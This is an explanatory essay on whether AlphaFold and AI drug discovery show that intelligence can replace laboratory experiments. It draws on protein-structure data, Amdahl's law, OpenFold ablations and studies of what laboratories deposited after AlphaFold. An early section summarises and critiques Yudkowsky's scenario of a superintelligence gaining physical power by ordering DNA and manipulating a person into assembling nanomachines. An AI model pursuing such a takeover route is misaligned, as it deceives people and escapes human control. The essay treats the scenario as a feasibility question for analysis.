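# Do AlphaFold and AI drug discovery show that intelligence can replace experiments?

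## The claim that thinking can replace experiments, and the arguments from principle

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape called the protein's structure. The structure largely determines what the protein can bind to and therefore what it does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from the gene, but predicting the shape from that order is hard, and for more than fifty years this was the best-known part of the "protein folding problem".

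The dependable way to learn a protein's structure was to measure it. A laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it, find conditions that suit the instrument and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail (Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). One structure takes months to years. Since 1971 structural biologists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which passed 250,000 entries in March 2026 (wwPDB, 2026, *2026 News*). About four in five entries come from X-ray work, according to the April count by the archive's American partner, RCSB PDB (2026). *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* puts the cost of replacing the archive at more than US$23 billion when it held some 230,000 structures, or roughly $100,000 per structure.

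AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures instead. In 2020 it entered a blind test in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. By 2024 a public database held more than 214 million of AlphaFold's predictions, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), and two of AlphaFold's creators had shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

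AlphaFold solved a slightly narrower problem than its reputation suggests. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023), in *3 = 1 + 2*, point out that it predicts a single shape from a sequence alignment, which lines up related proteins from many species to show which positions change together. In their view, predicting the real molecule's shape and movements from a single sequence was the goal still to be reached.

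Some writers on advanced AI conclude from these results that enough intelligence can replace slow experiments. This could mean at least three things. AI might make a particular experiment unnecessary, as when a biologist downloads a predicted structure instead of spending a year measuring it. AI might reduce how many experiments a result needs, so that a team makes and tests fifty molecules instead of a thousand. Or AI might need no experimental data at all, because it could work everything out from known physics. In practice, people defend a weaker version of this last claim, that the data humanity already has would be enough. AlphaFold is clear evidence that AI can make some particular experiments unnecessary, but poor evidence that AI could do without data, since it learned from an archive of experimentally measured structures. Much of the disagreement comes from people defending one of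 these claims while their opponents attack another.

### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, has come closest to defending the no-data claim. Around 2006 he sketched how a mind much smarter than people might gain physical power in about a week, with every step working on the first try. The mind would solve protein folding well enough to design proteins for specific jobs, email the DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and persuade somebody to mix the vials the laboratory sent back. The mixture would assemble into a primitive machine that builds better machines.

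Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about why so little trial and error should suffice. In the story, a humanity more intelligent than ours receives about four million bits of data through flickering stars. The data encode a picture from another universe, and further pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. By thinking for years about each frame, physicists work out much of that universe's physics. Their descendants later solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, again by thought, and order their own first nanomachines by post. For the aliens, who think very slowly, all of this takes three days. The moral is that human scientists waste nearly all the information in what they see. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

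He grants that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. One bit, a single yes-or-no answer, can be expected to rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. So *k* bits can at best single out one of 2^*k* equally likely hypotheses, and twenty bits are enough for a million. A frame of video holds millions of bits before compression, so the limit is far above anything Einstein did.

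The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky himself states two conditions. First, reaching the ceiling requires unlimited computing power, enough to simulate every simple universe and see which ones fit. Second, a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. An apple in mid-air may be evidence about gravity, but it is hard to see how it could help predict whether a new molecule will damage the liver.

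titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputed the apple claim directly, arguing that three frames would yield neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The same physicist then conceded that for most purposes this hardly matters. An AI with an internet connection can look general relativity up. What it cannot look up is how the known laws play out in some object that nobody has yet built.

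### Missing data and impossible sums

Another critic, who posts as Dankrad, argued against the nanomachine scenario that a more intelligent system can learn from less data but not from none, and that a new technology needs data about that technology. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it thoroughly. Nobody has a catalogue of well-understood parts for a new kind of nanomachine. Somebody would have to build prototypes in a good laboratory and report in detail how they failed. Unrelated experiments would not help much, because the designer needs data about that specific machine. Dankrad argued that the need for experiments would delay an AI, possibly for years, but did not call such machines impossible, and said that automated factories or better robots could shorten the delay.

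Yudkowsky answered that this style of thought would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008, people had told him that even a superintelligence might not solve protein folding. He had thought it the hardest step toward nanotechnology, so he argued only that a superintelligence could solve it for specially chosen proteins and made no claim about natural ones. AlphaFold, which is far short of superintelligence, then predicted the structures of natural proteins in general.

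This argument is fair against anyone who held that folding was simply too complicated to predict. They were wrong, and Yudkowsky had said so twelve years early. It is much weaker against Dankrad, who objected that data was missing. In the same reply, Yudkowsky describes AlphaFold as a kind of statistical force working on patterns in an existing database of biological proteins. That description is right, but Dankrad says the nanomachine designer would lack such a database.

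titotal's main objection concerns calculation. Ordinary chemistry follows from one equation, Schrödinger's, and a mind that could solve it exactly for any collection of atoms would have little use for a chemistry laboratory. The trouble is that every electron interacts with every other, so the solution has to cover all combinations of their positions at once. Divide each dimension of space into *K* points, and *N* electrons give *K*^(3*N*) combinations. For a salt crystal described with 28 electrons and a crude grid of 10 points, that is 10^84 numbers merely to write the state down, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system with 1,000 electrons needs 10^3000.

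Physicists use approximations instead, but these also take much longer as the number of electrons grows. Suppose a quick method handles 100 electrons in a minute and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. The quick method's running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the accurate method's with the fourth power. For 1,000 electrons, the quick method would take about sixteen hours and the accurate one about two years. For 10,000, they would take about two years and nineteen thousand years. In the physicist's comparison, the accurate method was still off by 8% on a basic electrical property of diamond.

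None of this proves that no better shortcut exists, and AlphaFold should make sceptics careful. Jumper and colleagues describe the physical simulation of even moderate-sized proteins as computationally intractable. Their network predicts protein structures without making that simulation tractable, drawing instead on the traces that evolution leaves in related sequences and on structures measured in laboratories. So a result can be impossible to calculate from first principles in practice and still be predictable, provided somebody has measured enough similar cases. This weakens arguments that rest on the exponential alone, but it doesn't support doing without the measurements.

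Materials scientists already use imperfect calculations to do fewer experiments. They run a rough simulation of thousands of candidate materials, discard perhaps nine in ten, run a slower and better simulation of the rest, and make only the last few in the laboratory. An error of 8% does little harm here because the simulations are only used to choose which materials to make.

Yudkowsky has a better reply than the appeal to AlphaFold's history, which is that a designer does not have to predict how an arbitrary protein folds. A designer can choose proteins that fold along steep paths that tolerate error, and avoid the harder cases. People do design working proteins by computer, and David Baker received the other part of the 2024 Nobel Prize for this. But Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, note that this work also depended critically on the archive's experimental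 structures. They work for the archive and so have good reason to stress the point, but it is hard to dispute, because people learned which proteins are easy largely from measured ones.

The freedom to choose also covers only the design itself. A drug designer picks the molecule, but not the target (the molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on) or the rest of the patient. Yudkowsky concedes a related gap, which is that AlphaFold does not let anyone specify a chemical function and get a protein that performs it in wet surroundings, as nanotechnology requires. Plans with many steps are also more likely to fail. If a plan has ten independent steps and each works as predicted 90% of the time, the whole plan works first time in 35% of cases. If each step works 99% of the time, the plan works in 90% of cases. Picking safe steps therefore helps a great deal if the designer knows which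 steps are safe, but with unfamiliar parts the usual way to find out is to test a few. Those parts can then be catalogued, so the next design needs less testing. The ability to choose tractable cases is a strong argument that fewer experiments are needed, but a weak argument that none are.

### Amodei's middle position

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and asks what would still limit them. He borrows the idea from economics that adding more of one input may not help if another is scarce. An air force short of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. He then asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when the other inputs stay fixed.

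He lists five things that limit those returns. Processes in the outside world take time, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow or animals age faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even vast extra computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Human constraints such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow things down, including clinical trials. Finally, physical laws cannot be broken. He thinks intelligence finds ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test in a dish that replaces a test in an animal.

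Even so, he expects AI to speed biology up about tenfold and deliver fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. He cites AlphaFold as a "proof of principle", but adds that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He argues mostly from history. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, since the 1980s, but took another twenty-five years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The delay suggests that a lack of insight limited progress.

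This is informed guesswork, as Amodei says, and the CRISPR example may seem overdue only because discoveries look that way in hindsight. But his argument does not depend on AI replacing experiments. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents instruments.

He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, but open to the idea of a thousand years' progress in five to ten. The average pace in the second case is at least as high as in the first, so his doubt is about how much can happen in the first year. Experiments take time to run and new equipment takes time to arrive. Each round of experiments also has to build on the last, and some number of rounds is unavoidable.

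### The bottleneck arithmetic

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, puts numbers on the intuition. Let a research project take one unit of time, with a share *s* spent thinking and the remaining 1 − *s* spent on experiments. Make the thinking *b* times faster and it now takes *s*/*b*, while the experiments take as long as before. So

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*b*)

| Share of time spent thinking (*s*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
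|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up 60% of a project's time, even instantaneous thinking would make the project only 2.5 times faster. Faster thinking alone could give Amodei's factor of ten only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time, which seems wrong for a field where people wait on cell cultures and mice.

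But the formula describes one project with a fixed list of experiments, and neither condition has to hold. A field can run many projects at once. A hundred teams working on a hundred independent problems produce a hundred times the results of one team, even though each team's cells grow no faster. Running more projects takes laboratories, equipment and money as well as intelligence, and it doesn't speed up discoveries that have to be made in sequence.

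Better choice of experiments is a bigger problem for the formula, because it shrinks the experimental time that the formula treats as fixed. Suppose good planning cuts that time to a fraction *r* of what it was. The speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − *s*)*r* + *s*/*b*). With *s* at 0.6, thinking instantaneous and *r* at a quarter, it is ten, where before it was 2.5. Cuts of that size are not absurd. A researcher with 1,024 equally likely explanations who tests them one at a time may need about a thousand experiments, but ten are enough if each can split the remaining explanations in half. Yudkowsky's limit on what a bit can achieve means that, with yes-or-no experiments, no amount of intelligence can get the expected number below ten. Real experiments seldom split the possibilities so neatly, though an instrument that returns thousands of readings at once can easily bring the number below ten. Amodei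 mentions smarter choice of experiments only in a footnote, but it probably deserved more attention, because whether a tenfold speed-up is plausible depends heavily on *r*.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a fuller model around Amodei's question. In the model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how well they perform them, and how much one weak task limits the benefit of doing the others well. For that last quantity, he mostly uses the value that corresponds to Amdahl's law. An earlier study he co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, estimated a value close to this for the typical field, although it used differences between people rather than machines.

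His model also lets a laboratory reallocate its budget. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because research speeds up by a factor of 1.5 when the machine tasks no longer slow it, and by another factor of 1.5 when the third of the budget that paid for them goes to the remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest require microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

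Automating more human tasks matters far more. If machines were infinitely capable, automating a quarter of what human researchers now do would make progress four times faster. Automating slightly more than half would make it ten times faster, and automating 90% would make it 225 times faster. These are generous upper bounds, because they treat every task done by machines, including laboratory apparatus, as infinitely productive. Even so, they show that Amodei's virtual biologist would have to be good at most of the job, however brilliant it was at any one part.

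Jones expects the effect of superintelligence to differ by field. It could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is cognition, such as pure mathematics or software design, but it might bring only a modest acceleration in fields such as drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. As an illustration, he says AlphaFold radically improved a narrow set of tasks but does not by itself speed up drug design as a whole very much, though he does not measure this.

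## What AlphaGo and AlphaFold needed in order to learn

Whether AI could do for the rest of biology what it did for protein structures depends on what it had to work with where it succeeded. The best example of learning without outside data is an earlier DeepMind system that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2016 a version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from the games of human experts beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

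AlphaGo Zero starts with a neural network set at random, so at first its moves make no sense. Given a board, the network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. Before every move, the program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and the move it picks is usually better than the one the network initially rated highest. When the game ends, the rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the network to give higher ratings to the moves the search selected and to predict the winner more accurately. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

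In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 19 a second. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver's team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting training.

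AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples, but it had to play millions of games. This was practical because simulated games cost almost nothing, and a move has the same consequences in them as on a real board. If each game had cost $100,000, the rough price of measuring one protein structure, the first three days of training would have cost $490 billion. AI had the same advantage with the famous open problems in mathematics that it solved in 2026, since a computer can check a proof without a laboratory.

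In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky took the result as evidence in an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought the knowledge that many people and firms had built up over a long time would prevent this. People had built up such knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of it.

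Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system where a program can practise against itself. He answered that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn it. He added that Hanson's side might now say the real world is full of facts that are slow to learn however fast the learner thinks. If so, he said, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

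Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more of these. Most real problems need complicated combinations of many tools, so he thought finding another one was weak evidence about broad ability.

That reply leaves Yudkowsky's challenge about slow facts mostly unanswered, and that challenge is the important part for experiments. He is right that human slowness is a poor guide to how fast a machine would learn from the same information. But good play in Go follows entirely from a short list of rules, and nobody has a list of rules that would let a computer work out a new drug's effect on the liver with anything near the amount of computation Go took.

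### How AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape

Proteins have no cheap simulator either, so AlphaFold had to learn from measurements instead.

An AlphaFold prediction starts with the order of the protein's amino acids. Standard search programs then look for related proteins in databases of sequences that biologists have recorded. Jumper and colleagues assembled one of these databases, which covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families and draws partly on catalogues of life in soil and the sea.

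The related sequences go into an alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position. Suppose that in sequences where the amino acid at position 20 is larger, the one at position 75 tends to be smaller. A likely reason is that the two touch in the folded protein, so a larger one leaves less room for the other. Many such hints together can rule out most of the shapes the chain might take.

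The network keeps one table for the alignment and another covering every pair of positions, and passes information between the two through 48 successive blocks. Its design takes account of the fact that if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The next part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network shifts and turns them until they form a plausible protein. It then feeds the result back in and repeats the process, making four passes in all. The output is a set of coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, plus a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. For a protein of 384 amino acids, this takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

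AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. The team then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch. Three in four of the new network's training examples were these predictions, and the rest were measured structures.

Training AlphaFold on its own confident predictions resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, but the rules of Go determine who won each game, so every game adds correct information. The only check on AlphaFold's predictions is its own confidence. The extra training still improved accuracy considerably, partly because the team hid some of the input, so the network had to reach the same answer from less information. But the network also reached high accuracy from measured structures alone, and without those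 it would have had no confident predictions to reuse.

The 2020 contest, CASP14, tested AlphaFold on 87 protein domains, which are compact units within proteins. AlphaFold's typical error across all atoms, not only the backbone, was 1.5 ångströms, compared with 3.5 for the best rival. On 3,144 protein chains with no close match among the training structures, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, so it was doing more than looking up near-identical proteins.

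AlphaFold's accuracy depended on having enough related sequences. It drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30, although going beyond 100 adds little. When Jumper's team reran the contest's proteins without two of their largest sequence collections, the average score fell by about six points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

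### Learning from one per cent of the structures

DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold network, but not the code and data for training a new one. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt both in *OpenFold* and matched AlphaFold's accuracy. They could then test how well the same design would do if trained on the results of far fewer experiments.

They trained it on random samples of the original protein chains and scored how well it reproduced the distances between nearby amino acids, with 1 being perfect. The last column below adds what the experiments would have cost at $100,000 per structure.

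| Protein chains in training | Share of full set | Score | Cost of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 | $13.2 billion |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 0.81 | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 | $100 million |

These scores come from short training runs. Full training on everything reaches about 0.90.

The first AlphaFold, the best system in the 2018 contest, had a median score of 0.62 after training on more than 100,000 chains. The new design did slightly better with 1,000. Ahdritz and colleagues call it a hundred times more data-efficient than its predecessor, which is probably about right, though the two scores come from different sets of test proteins. But a hundredth of the data was only enough to match the old AlphaFold, which was much less accurate than the new one trained on the full set. To get close to its full-data score, the new design needed 10,000 chains,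 a thirteenth of the full set.

The dollar figures are rough too, because they rest on an average replacement cost and one entry in the archive can contain several chains. Even so, better ideas cut the cost of the experiments needed for a given accuracy from more than $10 billion to something like $100 million. This suggests that progress doesn't depend only on more data, though reaching that accuracy still took roughly $100 million worth of experiments.

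Even this probably understates how much experimental data AlphaFold needed. The people who invented the better design had the whole archive to work with, and a contest every two years that tested competing methods against newly measured structures. A thousand structures might be enough for someone who already knows how to build AlphaFold, but that doesn't mean they would have been enough to invent it.

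Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole types of protein shape, called folds, from the training set and tested the system on them. Trained on only 5% of the known folds, about 2,000 chains, it still scored near 0.6 on the excluded ones. In another run, they trained it almost entirely on proteins made of helices, which are coiled stretches of the chain. It scored above 0.7 on proteins that mixed helices with flat sheets, though a few sheets had remained in the training set. The system seems to learn local patterns that recur in many proteins and combine them to predict shapes that were not in its training set.

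The variety of the training data mattered as well as the quantity. Training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types gave worse results than training on 5,000 chains picked at random. The choice of which structures to measure in the laboratory can therefore affect how much a network learns from the same number of them.

The table leaves out another large source of data, the sequence alignments that every one of these networks still received. Alignments carry a good deal of structural information, and older methods could predict some structures from them without learning from any measured structure. Each natural sequence comes from a protein that worked well enough for its organism to survive, so an alignment is in effect a record of trials that evolution has already run. Biologists only had to read the results by sequencing, which is much cheaper than measuring a structure. Ahdritz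 and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the design works on problems where evolution leaves no such record.

### Where confident predictions fail

AlphaFold's contest results are averages, but a laboratory usually cares about one protein, and often about one small part of it. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions directly with X-ray data. X-ray crystallography produces a map of where the electrons in a crystal are, and a researcher then builds a model of the protein to fit it. Terwilliger's team computed their maps without using the models in the archive, but they did use AlphaFold predictions, so any bias would probably favour AlphaFold.

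Many predictions fitted the maps very well, but their average correlation with the maps was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the models that researchers had deposited. Where AlphaFold was very confident (a score above 90), the median error was 0.6 ångströms, but one amino acid in ten was off by more than 2 ångströms. Some disagreement is normal because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals, but two crystal structures of the same protein typically differed by only 0.3 ångströms.

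Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone, matter to chemists because drugs often touch them. Of the side chains that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data, compared with 2% for pairs of crystal structures. Some of the errors were in important places. The papers describing these proteins singled out 733 amino acids, and 53 of them, also 7%, were among the clear errors.

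How much these errors matter depends on what the structure is used for. An error of half an ångström makes no difference to a biologist who wants to know which family a protein belongs to, but a misplaced side chain in the pocket where a drug binds might matter to a drug designer. Even in drug design, the practical loss can be smaller than you would expect from the measured error. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites earlier searches for new molecules that bind to a protein, in which AlphaFold's models led to about as many finds as experimental structures did, and of similar quality. This may be because some predictions that differ from the crystal structure show another shape the protein adopts.

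AlphaFold has more trouble with proteins that change shape drastically. Bryant and Noé trained a network with the same design on an archive from which they had removed proteins' alternative shapes. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), this network got 57% of those shapes right, but its successes involved small or moderate movements, and it consistently failed on proteins that refold part of their structure. The original AlphaFold gets some of these proteins right. Schafer and Porter used Bryant and Noé's network to examine why in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (2025), and attributed some of that success to shapes AlphaFold had seen in training.

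### Drug molecules and unfamiliar cases

A drug designer needs to know how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, predicts the structure of the protein and the molecule together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested it and three similar systems on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 measured combinations of proteins and small molecules that all became public after the systems' training data ended.

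A structure with a later date isn't necessarily a new problem, because laboratories often measure close relatives of earlier structures. So Škrinjar's team sorted the cases by how closely each resembled anything in the training data, comparing both the pocket and the way the molecule lay in it. All four systems did well on familiar cases and much worse on unfamiliar ones. They usually found the right pocket and got the protein roughly right, but had trouble placing the molecule. For familiar cases, copying the position of a similar molecule from the training data did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

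The unfamiliar cases did not seem to be physically harder. A conventional docking program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar molecules when the team gave it the correct shape of the pocket. That help is unrealistic, since the correct shape comes from the experiment a designer hopes to avoid, but the result suggests that the AI systems were missing something learnable.

Boltz-2, a newer system, trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor but showed no clear improvement on unfamiliar cases, so more data of the same sort may not help. A wider range of examples might, since the systems did better with molecules that appear in many different proteins. Škrinjar and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, by contrast, could draw on evolutionary evidence from billions of sequences. There is no such evidence for a newly invented drug, because it has no evolutionary history.

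In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, published *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, a technical report on its new system. IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the most unfamiliar group of cases in Runs N' Poses, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Isomorphic Labs also reports success with some pockets that open only when a molecule binds, a kind of case where AlphaFold 3 had failed.

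That is strong evidence against treating the earlier failure as a fixed limit, although IsoDDE still fails on half of the hardest cases. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who led the OpenFold work, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *An AlphaFold 4* (2026). Isomorphic has not disclosed its method, so it is hard to tell whether the gain came from better ideas or from more measurements. Its head of machine learning said its data strategy includes public data, synthetic data and sources it will try to license. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much such data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still finding large gains in public data.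 If Corso is right, IsoDDE is another case like OpenFold, where a better design got more out of existing experiments.

### Predicting how a cell responds

Much of biology lacks the single clear type of answer and the large shared archive that protein structure has. For example, drug researchers would like to predict how a cell's other genes respond when they switch one gene off or turn it up, because this can help them identify proteins worth targeting. The response varies with the type of cell and its condition, and no archive covers those combinations the way the Protein Data Bank covers protein shapes.

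Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods on this task. One of the simple methods predicted the effect of changing two genes at once by adding the measured effects of changing each gene alone. None of the deep-learning models did better than the simple methods, even though several had first trained on measurements from millions of cells, most of which had unaltered genes. Data from earlier gene-changing experiments helped a simple linear model considerably more than those measurements did.

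## What laboratories did once predictions were free

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. Laboratories could then decide for themselves whether the predictions were good enough to stop measuring, whatever AlphaFold had scored in tests. If the predictions were substitutes for experiments, few laboratories would pay $100,000 to measure a structure they could download. Deposits of experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank should therefore have fallen once laboratories had finished the projects they had under way, and they should have fallen most for proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

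### Deposits did not fall

The economists Hill and Stein (2026) looked for that drop in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. They counted 61,638 protein structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding Covid proteins and near-identical structures that a single team had deposited in bulk, and found no noticeable fall. By the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories weren't just clearing old projects. Papers reporting new structures kept appearing at about the same rate, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

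Biologists also did not switch to the proteins that AlphaFold handles badly. Its average confidence in the proteins they chose to measure fell by about one point out of 100, a small drop given that the typical spread between proteins is more than ten points.

A steady total is weaker evidence than it looks, because AlphaFold could have made some experiments pointless and a similar number of others possible. Habit may also help keep the total steady. Hill and Stein warn that structural biologists, many of them tenured, may continue the work they were trained for after it is no longer worth the money. They are somewhat reassured that leading journals still publish the results, although the reviewers are often structural biologists too.

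Crystallographers used the predictions to help work out structures from their X-ray data. An X-ray detector records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction, but not how the scattered waves line up with one another, which is also needed to work out a structure. Crystallographers usually get around this by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, generally one that shares at least 30% of its amino acids. Before AlphaFold, someone had to have measured that structure first. For proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, crystallographers used this method in just under half of cases, and the share rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting models they reported for proteins without a close measured relative, compared with about a tenth for other proteins.

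AlphaFold complemented experiments by replacing one awkward step, which made the whole experiment easier to finish. But proteins without a close relative made up only about 13% of the structures in Hill and Stein's count, so even a large increase in those structures would barely raise the total.

### More research on proteins nobody had measured

Hill and Stein also studied the much larger body of research that uses structures without producing any. They took about 547,000 proteins from a curated database, of which only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little to what biologists already knew about those proteins, but it was often the first detailed picture of the other 92%. If AlphaFold mattered, research on the second group should have grown faster than research on the first after 2021.

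Proteins with a structure started with at least nine times as many papers each as those without, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes. This assumes that, without AlphaFold, both groups would have changed at the same percentage rate, which seems reasonable because they moved roughly together from 2017 to 2020. After the release, research on the proteins without a structure rose by 16–25% relative to the others, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35–40%.

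The increase is relative, because the number of papers counted fell in both groups. On the broadest count, for every 100 papers in each group before AlphaFold, there were about 61 afterwards on proteins with a structure and 71 on proteins without one, a relative difference of 16%. The fall is probably due largely to the database's curators taking years to add recent papers. The result therefore describes a change in what biologists study, but doesn't show whether they were doing more research overall.

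The direction of the effect looks more certain than its size, which is also hard to reconcile with how rarely these papers cite AlphaFold. By 2024 only about 2% of all the protein papers cited it, and the rate was about 50% higher for proteins without a structure than for those with one. Yet if AlphaFold caused a 35% rise in papers on proteins without a structure, roughly a quarter of those papers would not have been written without it. Either most of the people it influenced did not cite it, which is possible when looking up a structure takes a minute, or something else also contributed to the rise.

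Early drug research showed no matching rise. Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database of tests that measure whether small molecules act on particular proteins. Their best estimate was a relative increase of 2% for proteins without an earlier structure. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a third, so the effect could be as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep much of this testing private.

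If the lack of a rise is real, Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project. Somebody first has to show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. They doubt the alternative explanation, that biologists had already measured the structures of the proteins worth aiming a drug at. They cite an American research programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs act on only about 15%. For the neglected proteins, the work of showing that they matter in a disease has only begun.

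### More follow-up work, fewer new folds

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, tried to separate the experiments that AlphaFold encourages from those it discourages. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and calculated what share of each one AlphaFold predicts with usable confidence (a score of at least 70). They then tested whether deposits after 2021 grew faster for proteins with a larger share, adjusting for factors such as protein length, family size and how much attention the protein had already received.

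| Kind of deposit | Full coverage compared with none | Best-covered quarter of proteins compared with worst |
|---|---|---|
| All deposits | +41% | +14% |
| Follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive | +64% | +21% |
| Newly observed shapes of a protein | +41% | +14% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% | −23% |
| New folds | −62% | −32% |

The first column gives the headline results, but almost all proteins have some coverage, and average coverage is 87%. The second column is closer to the differences that laboratories face.

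A 41% increase can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total, because it is measured relative to poorly predicted proteins. Suppose that laboratories deposit 100 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones, and that after AlphaFold they deposit 117 and 83. The well-predicted proteins now get 41% more deposits than the others, and the total is still 200. The difference would also be 41% if the numbers had become 141 and 100, but the total would have risen by a fifth. Mohnen and Gans can't tell these cases apart, because they attribute any change shared by all proteins to the passage of time.

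Before adjustment, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold covers worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better electron microscopes, which image frozen proteins and have made it easier to study large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes, which AlphaFold tends to cover less well. That explanation is sensible, but it means the 41% depends on having separated the effects of the two technologies correctly.

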